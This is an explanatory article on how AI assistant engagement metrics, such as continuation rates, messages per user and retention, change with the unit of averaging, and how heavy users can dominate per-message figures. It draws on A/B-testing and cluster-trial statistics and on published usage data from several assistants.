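# Heavy users and the unit of averaging in AI assistant engagement metrics

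## What assistant engagement metrics count and where they are used

An engagement metric is a figure that a company computes from the use of its product, such as the number of messages sent, the minutes spent, the length of conversations, or the number of people who come back. Companies used these metrics to judge websites and phone apps long before they had AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT that reply to whatever a user types or says. Similar metrics now also appear in public reports on adoption, in the tests companies use to decide which version of a model users get, and in the data used to train the next version.

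Many of these figures are averages, and the result can depend on what the company averages over. Suppose a company tests a new version of its assistant on a hundred people. Five of them write all day and send most of the messages, while the other ninety-five ask something now and then. The company measures the share of the assistant's replies that users follow with another message. Under the new version, that share rises for the five heavy users and falls slightly for the other ninety-five. The share across all replies goes up because most replies go to the heavy users, even though most users are slightly worse off by the company's own measure.

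The company's arithmetic is correct, but it could have picked a different unit of averaging, meaning the thing that counts once in the average. A per-message average counts each message once, and a per-conversation average counts each conversation once, however long it is. An equal-user average calculates a rate for each person and then averages those rates, so someone who asks for a recipe on Sundays counts as much as someone who writes all day.

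### Where a message, a conversation and a session end

A message is one input that a user sends, but counting messages requires a rule. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted "chat rounds" in an experiment on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based assistant. A round starts when the user writes and covers everything the assistant sends back, including files, until the user writes again. They also merged consecutive messages from the same sender, so a thought typed as three quick messages counts as one instead of three.

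A conversation is one thread of messages between a user and the assistant. Whoever designs the product or analyses the log decides where the thread ends. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested a diet-coaching chatbot on Telegram and defined a conversation as a run of messages with no more than five minutes between them. A user who asked about lunch and sent a follow-up more than five minutes later, after cooking it, had started a second conversation. During the 18-day experiment on Agnes AI, each user could have only one thread, so everything they wrote belonged to one conversation. In that case, averaging per conversation gives the same result as averaging per user. ChatGPT falls between the two because a user can open a new thread for every question or keep one going for weeks.

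Session boundaries can differ even within one product. *Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that keeps a text chat's history until the user types a reset command, but opens a new session each time someone speaks the wake word and clears that session when it ends. Ten spoken requests in a day, each begun with the wake word, therefore make ten sessions, while ten typed requests may all go into one thread that continues the following week.

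Because threads vary so much, analysts often divide the log into sessions instead. A session is a stretch of continuous use that ends after a set period of inactivity, usually 30 minutes. According to *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014), earlier researchers took the average gap between a person's actions, added one and a half standard deviations and got 25.5 minutes, which later work rounded up to 30. Some critics found that the rule distorted long sessions, and others found that it did no better than chance at separating one search task from the next. The 2014 paper argued for a one-hour cutoff instead.

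Studies of assistants also disagree about how long a gap should end a session. In the Agnes AI experiment, Li and colleagues used 30 minutes, then repeated the main analysis with 60 and 90 and got similar results. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which tracks web traffic by household, starts a new ChatGPT session when more than an hour passes between two loads of the same conversation. The median gap was 13 seconds when a household loaded the same conversation twice in a row, and about 82 minutes when it loaded a different one in between. An hour separates those two patterns fairly well, but any cut-off misclassifies some cases. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017), a study of an assistant whose replies came from crowd workers, gives the example of a user who fell silent for 40 minutes and then wrote "Thanks". The system logged that word as a new session,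 so a per-session average would give it as much weight as the whole exchange before it.

An active day is a day on which a user sends at least one message. An active user is someone who sends at least one message within a longer window, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sets at seven days. Neither metric measures volume, so a day with a single "hello" counts the same as a day with six hours of conversation.

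### Rates, counts and thresholds

From these units companies build three families of metric.

A rate is a share of events, such as the share of replies that draw another message. Another example is the retry rate, the share of replies that the user asks the chatbot to write again. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defined this rate for Chai, an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

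A count is a total divided by the number of users or sessions, such as messages per user, minutes per user, or messages per session. Counts have no upper limit, and one person who sends 2,000 messages adds as much to the total as 200 people who send ten each.

A threshold measure records only whether each user reached a mark. Retention, the share of users who return after a given time, and the share of users active on at least three days in a week are both threshold measures. Each user adds either zero or one, so nobody can dominate the figure, but the measure misses changes that don't cross the mark. A person who goes from three active days to seven does not change the three-day measure. Chai's researchers came to regard retention as an imperfect guide for a related reason. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) argues that good conversations keep people on the app for longer, and so adds a measure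 of average time spent per visiting user.

The continuation rate, the share of assistant replies that users answer within the same session, can be calculated from the mean session length. In a log with N replies in C sessions, only the last reply in each session goes unanswered, so the rate is (N − C)/N. This equals 1 − 1/L, where L is the mean session length, N/C. On Agnes AI, 9,586 users averaged 10.8 chat rounds each over a total of 16,511 sessions, which gives about 6.3 rounds per session and a continuation rate of 84%. Counting each user's whole thread as one conversation raises the rate to 91%, even though the users' behavior is the same.

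Irvine and his co-authors reported that one change to their chatbot lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. If conversations had averaged ten messages before the change (a made-up figure), a 70% increase would bring the average to 17. By the formula, the share of replies that drew another message would rise from 90% to 94%, so the same change could be reported as an increase of 70% or of four percentage points, depending on the metric.

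In the nutrition trial, the change in engagement depended heavily on the measure. Li and colleagues followed 81 people in three groups for seven weeks. In the group with the fullest set of features, the average participant sent 27.75 messages in the first week and 13.39 in the last, a drop of about half. Conversations, counted by the five-minute rule, fell by about a sixth, from 7.54 to 6.25, while days of use rose slightly, from 4.93 to 5.14. Days of use is the least reliable sign of interest here, because participants had agreed to use the chatbot at least five times a week, received gift vouchers for taking part, and got an evening reminder if they were inactive.

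Meta combines the families in its tests of social chatbots. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company judges the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and give formulas for two metrics:

- Engagement breadth takes, for each user, the share of days in the test on which he or she was active, and averages those shares over all users. It is an equal-user average.
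- Engagement depth adds up some total of use, such as messages or time, and divides it by the number of users who showed any engagement at all. It is a count per user, so heavy users can still dominate it.

The depth metric's denominator excludes people who don't use the assistant, so a version that puts off the most casual users can raise depth without anyone using the product more.

### Reporting, launching, training

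Companies use these figures to describe their products publicly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that by July 2025 some 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. That is roughly 26 messages per user, though a typical user may have sent a very different number. A year later OpenAI announced that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. OpenAI's regularly updated statistics page, *Signals individual data*, ranks countries by messages per person and breaks topics down by share of messages. A topic's share therefore depends on how many messages people send about it as well as on how many people bring it up. For a subset of about 130,000 users, *How People Use ChatGPT* used one sample that weighted users by message volume and another that included at most six messages from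 any one user.

Companies also use these metrics to decide what to release. The standard tool is the A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their metrics. Meta runs one for every update to its character models, typically with 10% of traffic on each version, and reads the result after a week. Nie and colleagues name the changes in breadth and depth as the primary indicators of success. The two can change by quite different amounts. One version raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, while another left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%.

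Companies have an incentive to use quicker measures because measuring 30-day retention takes 30 days and requires keeping the same people on the same version throughout. Chai therefore tracked mean conversation length over about twelve hours. Only a version that beat the previous best went on to a month-long retention test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. A change that made conversations shorter but brought more people back would not have reached the retention test.

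The third use is training. Irvine and colleagues labelled a reply as engaging if the user wrote back, and trained a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies, to predict the label. In their initial tests, the chatbot drafted four replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. They credit this approach with the longer conversations and a rise in retention of more than 30%. Meta relied less on such signals. It trained a model to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes of a reply, so a user who thought about a reply for fifteen minutes before responding counted as having left. Meta used this prediction, along with one for thumbs-up reactions, to select training examples, while the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators.

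The unit of averaging also affects models trained on replies, because every reply can become a training example and people who write more supply more of them. Meta capped each character at 3% of the conversations in its training selection so that popular characters would not dominate. The main constraints its researchers list do not include a similar cap for individual users.

### Two kinds of heavy user

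A heavy user is someone near the top of the distribution of messages sent or time spent. Studies define the cutoff differently.

Heavy users include at least two different kinds of people. Companion-style users come to the assistant for affection, emotional support, or a role-play that continues from one evening to the next. Power users come mainly for work or some skilled task. A programmer, for instance, may send request after request until the code runs. If one user of each kind sends 300 messages a day, they look the same in a message count, though they may want opposite things from the next version. The companion-style user may welcome a warm reply that invites an answer, while an extra message from the programmer often means that the last reply was wrong.

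Which users count as "heavy" also depends on the measure. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that predates ChatGPT, and compared the 10% of users with the most sessions to the 10% with the longest sessions. Users who came most often had shorter sessions on average, and those with very long sessions came back less, so the two groups would have contained largely different people.

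### Accounts and people

These metrics assume that a company can tell its users apart, but it can do so only roughly, because it counts accounts rather than people. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of ChatGPT accounts to somewhat exceed the number of people. They count logged-in users by email address, and one person may have several. They count users who are not logged in by browser cookie, so anyone who clears their cookies, or switches from laptop to phone in the same week, is counted as two users.

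Splitting one person's use across accounts makes heavy use look lighter than it is. Someone who sends 100 messages from each of two accounts appears as two moderate users and counts twice in an equal-user average. Split accounts can also affect experiments. Agnes AI assigned its two versions by user ID, so a person with two accounts could have used both. Sharing an account has the opposite effect, because a family on one login looks like a single heavy user with unusually wide interests. A script that sends requests through an ordinary account can also look like the heaviest user. The household data on ChatGPT sessions can't separate family members, because the household is the smallest unit they record.

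Exclusions add to the gap. The main sample of messages used by Chatterji and his co-authors excludes logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. OpenAI's statistics page covers only individual plans and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. A programmer who works in Codex all day and asks ChatGPT one question in the evening appears in these statistics as a light user.

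## How the choice of unit sets each user's weight

Rates differ from person to person, so a single rate for a whole product is a weighted average of its users' rates, and the unit of averaging sets the weights. Let user i send nᵢ messages, and let xᵢ be that user's rate. Here the rate will be the share of the assistant's replies that the user answers within ten minutes. With N users in all, the two main formulas are:

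- per-message average = Σnᵢxᵢ / Σnᵢ
- equal-user average = Σxᵢ / N

If the assistant replies once to each message, nᵢxᵢ is the number of replies that user i answered in time, so the first formula is the total number of replies answered in time divided by the total number of replies. It also equals the average of the users' rates, weighted by each user's share of the messages. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (Jin and Ba, 2021) makes the same point about websites, where clicks divided by page views is an average of users' click rates that gives more weight to more active users.

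A hypothetical assistant has 1,000 users. Over a month, 980 light users each send 20 messages across 10 conversations, and 20 companion-style users each send 2,000 messages across 40 conversations. The companion-style users are 2% of the users, but they account for 7.5% of the 10,600 conversations and 67% of the 59,600 messages. At first, the light users answer 40% of replies within ten minutes and the companion-style users answer 60%. After the company changes the assistant, the companion-style users' rate rises by 10 percentage points and the light users' rate falls by 3. For now, each user still sends the same number of messages.

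| Unit of averaging | Weight of the 20 heavy users | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 67% | 53.4% | 59.1% | +5.7 points |
| Conversation | 7.5% | 41.5% | 39.5% | −2.0 points |
| User | 2% | 40.4% | 37.7% | −2.7 points |

A company that averaged per message would keep the change, and one that averaged either of the other ways would probably drop it.

The per-conversation figure is close to the per-user figure because heavy users send a hundred times as many messages as the others but open only four times as many conversations. The number of conversations depends on where threads end. If the app started a new thread after every 20 messages, the heavy users would have 100 conversations each, and the per-conversation change would be −0.8 points. If their threads were only two messages long, like the light users', the change would be +5.7 points, the same as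 the per-message figure.

With message weights, the 10-point gain among the heavy users would offset a loss of up to 20 points among the light users. With equal weights, the heavy users' rate would have to rise by 147 points to offset a 3-point loss among the rest, which is impossible because a percentage can't rise by more than 100 points. Equal weights can therefore hide a large effect on a small group.

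These three averages belong to a wider family. *Saturation in G* (2026), a paper on trials that assign whole groups to treatments, defines the family using a single weight λ. Setting λ to the group's size gives the average over individuals, and setting it to 1 gives the average over groups. For an assistant, λ can be the user's number of messages, the user's number of conversations, or 1, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one of them.

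### Why the averages differ

Write n̄ for the mean number of messages per user and x̄ for the equal-user average. Dividing the top and bottom of the per-message formula by N turns it into the mean of nᵢxᵢ divided by n̄. The covariance of n and x, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, is the mean of nᵢxᵢ minus n̄ times x̄. Substituting one into the other gives

per-message average − equal-user average = Cov(n, x) / n̄

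The same identity holds for the effect of a change if xᵢ is the change in each user's rate and message counts stay fixed. In the example, the mean of nᵢxᵢ is 341.2, n̄ is 59.6 and x̄ is −2.74, so the covariance is 504.5. Dividing by 59.6 gives 8.46 points, the difference between the per-user average of −2.74 and the per-message average of +5.72.

The gap disappears when everybody sends the same number of messages, or when users' rates have no tendency to rise or fall with volume. If the change had lowered the rates of light and heavy users by 3 points each, all three averages would have fallen by 3 points, even with two-thirds of the messages coming from 20 people. So the unit matters only when heavy users differ from the others. Heavy users can also differ without creating a gap, because covariance picks up only a straight-line tendency. For example, a change that helps fairly heavy users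 and hurts the very heaviest can leave the two averages equal.

The choice of unit also matters more when usage is more unequal. The gap equals the correlation between n and x, times the standard deviation of x, times the coefficient of variation of n (its standard deviation divided by its mean). In the example, the coefficient of variation is 4.65, so the gap is more than four times the typical difference between users' rates. The choice would hardly have mattered if the 20 heavy users had sent 40 messages each instead of 2,000, because the same effects would have moved the per-message average by −2.5 points and the equal-user average by −2.7.

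### Hospitals in place of users

Medical statisticians know this problem from cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole clusters of people, such as hospitals, schools or villages, to a treatment. The treatment effect can be averaged over participants or over clusters. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate the difference with a fictional trial of six clusters. Three have 10 participants each and a treatment effect of 5, and three have 100 participants each and an effect of 1. The participant-average treatment effect is 1.4, and the cluster-average treatment effect is 3. They use the term informative cluster size for any link between a cluster's size and its outcomes.

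The choice of unit can also reverse the direction of an effect. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* describes a 2022 example in which four-fifths of a state's students gain 1 and one-fifth lose 2. The average effect over students is +2/5. If the state had equal numbers of large and small schools, with all the gains in the large schools and all the losses in the small ones, the average over schools would be −1/2.

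Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, derive the covariance identity for such trials and use it to build a statistical test of whether the two averages differ. They distinguish Type A informative cluster size, where outcomes depend on cluster size, from Type B, where the treatment's effect depends on it. The 1,000 users show both. Heavy users started from 60% and others from 40%, so the per-message and per-user rates were 13 points apart before the company changed anything. When the change is measured as a difference between two rates, only the difference in effects, +10 against −3, separates the two estimates. If the company reported an odds ratio instead, the two averages could disagree even when the effect was the same for everyone, because the odds ratio for a combined population is generally not an average of the odds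 ratios for groups with different starting points.

In a hospital trial, the patient is the individual and the hospital is the cluster. In an assistant's logs, the person is the cluster and each message is an individual, so the participant-average effect corresponds to the per-message average, not the average over people. Kahan et al. say that the participant-average effect will be of most interest in a trial meant to reduce deaths, because it gives the effect on the population. That reasoning doesn't carry over to messages just because patients and messages are both the smaller unit. Their example of a trial to curb unnecessary antibiotics is closer to the assistant case. There, doctors are the clusters and patients the individuals, and the average over doctors may also be of interest because it describes how doctors' habits changed.

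There is less evidence from real trials than there is theory. In *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) re-analysed a trial of blood-transfusion rules in six hospitals, computing both averages for 17 outcomes. The two averages differed by more than 10% for five outcomes. On a quality-of-life scale, the average over patients was 4.15 and the average over hospitals was 2.84, but both confidence intervals included zero and they overlapped heavily, so chance could explain the difference. The largest hospital also had only about twice as many patients as the smallest. A re-analysis of another trial, in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, produced odds ratios from 1.38 (not statistically significant) to 1.83 (significant), but the analysts varied both the weights and whether to compare treatments within clusters or across the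 whole population.

*CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), guidance published in the *BMJ* in May, tells trial investigators to state how they weight individuals and clusters when they define the effect they want to measure. It does not recommend one weighting over the other.

Software companies have found the same disagreement in their own tests. Chow (2019), in *Not all mobile devices are equal*, compared averages per event with averages per user in 152 A/B experiments at Snapchat and found that 10.06% of results differed in statistical significance, direction, or both. The metrics measured how well the app performed on people's phones, and heavy users tended to have better phones. The other results agreed, which fits the identity. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked at eBay, report in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* that the two averages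 also pointed in opposite directions in some tests of eBay's search page.

### When a change alters how much people write

A new version of an assistant may change how many messages people send, and then a per-message average can move even if no one's rate changes. Suppose the light users' rate stays at 40% and the heavy users' at 60%, but light users go from 20 messages each to 19 and heavy users from 2,000 to 2,100. The per-message average rises from 53.4% to 53.9% because a larger share of the messages now comes from heavy users, who answer quickly more often. The equal-user average stays at 40.4%.

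The eBay paper gives a more extreme invented example. In the old version, one group of users has 200 successes in 300 tries and another has 10 in 30. In the new version, the first group has 20 in 24 and the second has 100 in 200. Each group's rate rises by about 17 points, and so does the average of the two rates, but the pooled rate falls from 64% to 54% because most of the tries now come from the group with the lower rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Nie and colleagues at eBay treat a disagreement between the two averages as a warning sign and advise analysts to look at each group separately.

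Jin and Ba advise testing the denominator separately, because the ratio is hard to interpret if a change has moved the denominator. The ratio can rise just because light users have left, as with Meta's depth metric. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, a 2024 paper from the short-video platforms ShareChat and Moj, points out that a ratio can also fall when likes and video plays both rise, as the company wants. If plays rise faster than likes, likes per play will fall.

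Equal weights don't remove this difficulty. If a user sends nothing, nᵢ is zero and their rate is undefined, so an equal-user average has to leave them out. If a new version drives away the people who seldom answered, the average over those who stay goes up.

### How much information the average contains

Unequal weights also make an average less precise. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a measure of this loss in 1965. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a CRAN guide for users of the statistical software R, gives it as 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights. Dividing the number of people by this figure gives the effective sample size, which is (Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ² when each person's weight is their message count, nᵢ.

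For the 1,000 users, the numerator is 59,600 squared and the denominator is 80,392,000, so the effective sample size is about 44. A per-message average over them is about as precise as an equally weighted average over 44 people, and its margin of error is nearly five times as wide as that of an equal-user average. Almost all of the loss in precision comes from the 20 heavy users, who together have two-thirds of the weight. Weighting by conversations gives an effective sample size of 864.

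The figure of 44 rests on the assumption that each user supplies one piece of information, however much they write. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, a Statistics Canada article, Kish derived the formula for weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency. Unequal weights can sometimes be quite efficient, and they are here if a user's messages are nearly independent of one another. In that case, 2,000 messages contain about a hundred times as much information as 20, and weighting users equally discards most of it.

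The eBay paper shows how to tell the two situations apart. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome of a single message and ρ the correlation between two messages from the same user. The variance of one user's rate is then

σ²{(1 − ρ)/nᵢ + ρ}

Only the first term shrinks as the user sends more messages. If ρ is zero and the true rate is 40%, the observed rate will typically be off by 11 points for someone with 20 messages and by about one point for someone with 2,000. Someone who sent a single message has an observed rate of either 0% or 100%. The main statistical objection to an equal-user average is that it gives that rate the same weight as one based on thousands of messages.

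That objection weakens quickly as ρ rises. With ρ at 0.2, the standard error in the example is about 0.8 points for the equal-user average and 3.3 for the per-message average. The paper also gives a rule for finding the value of ρ at which the two standard errors are equal. That value was about 0.3 in one of the paper's simulations, but it is 0.0015 in the example because usage is so uneven. If users have habits of answering quickly or slowly, ρ will be higher than that, so with usage like this the equal-user average will nearly always have the smaller standard error.

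The same researchers also propose weights that minimize noise, proportional to nᵢ / (1 + (nᵢ − 1)ρ). These are message weights at ρ = 0 and equal weights at ρ = 1. With ρ at 0.01, the 20 heavy users would get about 10% of the weight and the measured change would be −1.7 points, which is neither the effect on the average message nor the effect on the average user. The proposal assumes that all users share one true rate, so that any set of weights estimates the same number and only the noise matters. That assumption fails when heavy users differ from the rest. Kahan and his co-authors criticize some of the standard models in medical trials for the same reason, because those models use weights designed for efficiency and can give biased estimates of both average effects when effects vary with cluster size.

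### Two ways to give users equal weight

An analyst can compute an equal-user average directly from the messages by weighting each one by 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of messages that user sent. A message from a light user who sent 20 gets a weight of 1/20, and one from a heavy user who sent 2,000 gets 1/2,000, so each person's messages have a total weight of 1. Kahan and his colleagues recommend the same weights for the cluster-average effect.

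The other method is to sample users first, and then draw one message from each. A random sample of 1,000 messages from the example would include about 671 from the 20 heavy users. Drawing one message from each of the 1,000 users gives 20 from heavy users and 980 from light ones. One such sample leaves out most of the log, so statisticians repeat the sampling many times and average the results. According to *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, repeated sampling and weighting by 1/nᵢ give the same answer in large samples, and weighting needs less computing. Sampling is still useful when people have to read the messages, because they don't have to classify all 59,600.

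A cap on messages per user, such as the limit of six in one of Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT samples, is a compromise. In the example, where everybody sends at least 20 messages, that cap would weight all users equally. In a log where many people send only one or two, a user who reaches the cap would still count three to six times as much as those people.

Both methods require nᵢ to be the number of the user's events that enter this metric, which may be smaller than the user's total number of messages. In the transfusion trial, Kahan and his co-authors recalculated cluster sizes for every outcome because some patients had missing data for some outcomes.

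An equal-user average still gives heavy users too much weight if the analyst samples messages first. If a company stores a random 1% of the messages in the example, each heavy user will have about 20 messages in the sample, but a light user has only an 18% chance of appearing at all. The sample will contain about 178 light users and all 20 heavy ones, so heavy users make up 10% of the people in it instead of 2%. An equal-user average would then show a change of −1.7 points instead of −2.7. Weighting each sampled message by 1/nᵢ, with nᵢ taken from the full log, corrects this. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) explains that short tests have a similar bias because light users are less likely to appear during the test.

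### Counts per user and their alternatives

Heavy users can dominate messages per user, even though it divides by the number of users, because the numerator is a count of messages. Suppose again that the light users drop from 20 messages to 19 and the heavy users rise from 2,000 to 2,100. Messages per user rises from 59.6 to 60.6, although 98% of users are sending fewer messages.

Other summaries of the same 1,000 users give a different picture:

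| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per user | 59.6 | 60.6 | +1.7% |
| Median | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| Mean, each user capped at 100 messages | 21.6 | 20.6 | −4.5% |
| Geometric mean (average of logarithms, converted back) | 21.9 | 20.9 | −4.8% |
| Mean of each user's percentage change | | | −4.8% |
| Share of users with at least 20 messages | 100% | 2% | −98 points |
| Share of users with at least 15 messages | 100% | 100% | none |

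The median is the number of messages sent by the user in the middle. It doesn't change when heavy users write more, but it also misses many other changes. In the original month, 480 of the light users could have stopped writing altogether and the median would still have been 20. Reporting several percentiles captures some of what the median misses. *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (2019) describes how LinkedIn added percentiles to its testing platform, which had reported thousands of metrics, all of them averages. LinkedIn first used percentiles for page loading times, and the paper suggests tracking the 20th, 50th and 90th percentiles of revenue alongside the average. In the example, the median falls from 20 to 19 while the 99th percentile rises from 2,000 to 2,100, so reporting both shows most of what changed.

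A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of users at each end and averages the rest. With 5% cut from each end, the example gives 20 before and 19 after. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) favors trimmed means because usage data typically include many people who do nothing and a few who do a great deal, which makes changes hard to detect with ordinary tests.

Capping, which statisticians call winsorizing, keeps the heavy users but counts each of them only up to a limit. How much it reduces their weight depends mainly on that limit. A cap at the 99th percentile would change nothing in the example of 1,000 users, because the 20 heavy users fill the whole top 2%. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes an even higher cap, at the 99.999th percentile, which typically affects fewer than five users in an experiment.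 That cap is meant to catch data errors and freak events, so it leaves the weight of ordinary heavy users unchanged. A lower cap reduces that weight but can also discard real effects. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) found that capping usually gave much more accurate estimates than the plain mean, but that it loses valid information when a large effect puts more users in the tail. In the example, a cap at 100 messages would hide the heavy users' extra 100 messages.

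Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal amounts. A rise from 2,000 to 2,100 counts the same as a rise from 20 to 21, so the average of the logarithms follows the typical user fairly closely. Zero has no logarithm, so a common way to include users who send nothing is to add one to every count first. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the result then depends on the unit of measurement whenever the change being studied affects how many people are at zero. For someone who goes from no messages to 10, the logarithm rises by 2.4. If the company counts words instead, at 20 words a message, it rises by 5.3. For someone who goes from 20 messages to 40, the rise is about 0.7 in either unit. Counting words instead of messages would therefore more than double the weight of newcomers relative to existing users, probably without the company noticing. Chen and Roth also re-ran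 the analyses in published economics papers that used a similar transformation. Multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a switch from dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100% in half of them.

The mean of each user's percentage change has the same problem with zero, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. It also exaggerates noise from small counts. If a user alternates between two and four messages a month, the count rises by 100% one month and falls by 50% the next, for an average of +25% with no real growth. An A/B test can't compute this mean directly, because each user sees only one version and their behavior with the other is unknown.

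Chen and Roth prove that these difficulties have no complete solution. When some people send no messages, no measure can at once be an average of individual effects, be independent of units, and be computable from a test in which each person gets one version. One alternative they suggest is the change in the mean as a percentage of the old mean. This is the change in messages per user again, +1.7% in the example, so heavy users keep their influence. Another is to state how much a move from zero to one message is worth compared with a given percentage increase. A third is to estimate separately how many people write at all and how much those people write.

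Threshold measures avoid the zeros, but their results depend heavily on where the threshold is set, as the last two rows of the table show. The share of users who reach 20 messages collapses, while the share who reach 15 doesn't change, although the behavior is identical. Threshold measures still did well at ShareChat and Moj, where analysts used records of 153 A/B tests from 2023 to compare about 100 metrics with the company's long-run goal. Raw counts, such as total likes or video plays, sometimes gave a significant result in the wrong direction, which *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* attributes to the few "power users" who generate most of those events. Measures such as the number of days on which a user watched at least a set number of videos were strong and sensitive guides to the goal. The analysts caution that these lessons are specific to their two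 platforms.

A company can use more than one measure. The 2026 paper on money metrics recommends showing experimenters the raw figure next to an adjusted one that gives the heaviest spenders less weight. If the two figures move in opposite directions, the effect is probably concentrated among those spenders. For rates, the covariance identity makes this comparison exact, because the gap between the per-message and equal-user averages measures how strongly the effect varies with users' message volume.

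### A sports assistant whose measures diverged

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Agent*, published figures for a real assistant on which a count per user and a threshold measure moved by very different amounts. The product answers questions about sports statistics for users in mainland China. Its makers at Alibaba launched it in June 2026 and then upgraded it over the summer. They compared a 30-day window in July, before the upgrade, with one in October, and expressed each October figure as a multiple of July's:

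- questions per user: 1.36
- sessions with at least three questions: 1.50 (as a share of all sessions)
- users with at least three sessions: 2.26 (as a share of all users)
- users active on at least three days: 2.27 (as a share of all users)
- users who came back exactly seven days after their first active day: 2.39 (as a share of eligible users)

All five measures went up, so the choice of measure affected the size of the improvement but not its direction. Questions per user grew by about a third, while the share of people who made a habit of the product, according to the threshold measures, more than doubled.

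Those two statements are compatible if October's regular users asked fewer questions each than July's. Suppose, for illustration, that in July 10% of users were active on at least three days and asked 20 questions each, while the rest asked two each. The average is 3.8 questions per user. Now suppose the share of regular users rises to 22.7% by October and everyone else still asks two questions. For the average to reach 1.36 times its July value, regular users must ask about 16 questions each. If they still asked 20, it would reach 1.6 times. The same pattern would appear if a few extremely heavy users in July had left or slowed down by October.

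Chen and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences to the upgrade alone, because the windows fell in different parts of the sports calendar. Their data show that questions change sharply between the off-season and the regular season. July was also only the product's second month, when many users may have been trying it out. The company withheld the absolute values, so outside readers can't check whether regular users went from 10% to 23% of the total or from 1% to 2.3%, or how many of the questions in either month came from a handful of people.

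## How concentrated assistant use is in usage logs

A usage log records people's activity in a product, such as when each message was sent and from which account. In the invented example of 1,000 users, 2% of them sent 67% of the messages, and some logs from real assistants are about as uneven. The simplest measure of concentration is the share of all use that comes from the heaviest few percent of users. Where nobody has published that share, the gap between the mean and the median gives a rough idea, because a few very heavy users raise the mean without changing the median.

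### Minutes a day among young people

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured the time that 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 spent on AI apps between September 2024 and April 2025. Their families had all installed Aura, a commercial app for parental monitoring. About a third of the children (2,072) used an AI app. These users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day.

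In the study, a quarter of the users averaged no more than 0.04 minutes a day, half no more than 0.18, and three-quarters no more than 0.84. These quartiles mean that the lighter half, 1,036 children, spent at most about 114 minutes a day in total, less than the heaviest user alone. The top quarter accounted for at least 89% of the minutes. The coefficient of variation of daily minutes was 4.45, close to the 4.65 in the example of 1,000 users. By Kish's formula, an average that weighted these 2,072 children by their minutes would be about as precise as an equally weighted average over 100 of them.

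The minutes are mostly time spent typing, because the researchers relied on keystrokes and added network data only for ChatGPT. A child who types one line to a companion app and reads the reply for ten minutes adds almost nothing to the total. Children whose parents monitor their phones may also use AI less than others do. The totals combine all the apps, so the heaviest users could have been doing homework or talking to a fictional character. ChatGPT reached 79% of the users, but seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users were marketed for companionship.

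OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers on October 7, 2026. Teens average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight, The Indian Express reported. The share of teen use that comes from those long sessions depends on how often they happen. Suppose 2% of teens had a three-hour session every day and the average for all teens was 15 minutes. The long sessions would then account for 3.6 minutes per teen per day (2% of 180 minutes), or 24% of the total. The other 98% of teens would average about 11.6 minutes.

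| How often the 2% have a three-hour session | Minutes per day, spread over all teens | Share of all minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 3.6 | 24% |
| Once a week | 0.51 | 3.4% |
| Once in 30 days | 0.12 | 0.8% |

The 24% is an illustration, because OpenAI's report does not establish that the 2% of teens had such sessions daily. They could have had just one during a week or a month. Both of OpenAI's figures are also upper limits. A lower percentage of teens would reduce the share, while a lower average would increase it. With daily sessions, the share would be 12% if 1% of teens had them, and 36% if 2% had them and the average was 10 minutes instead of 15.

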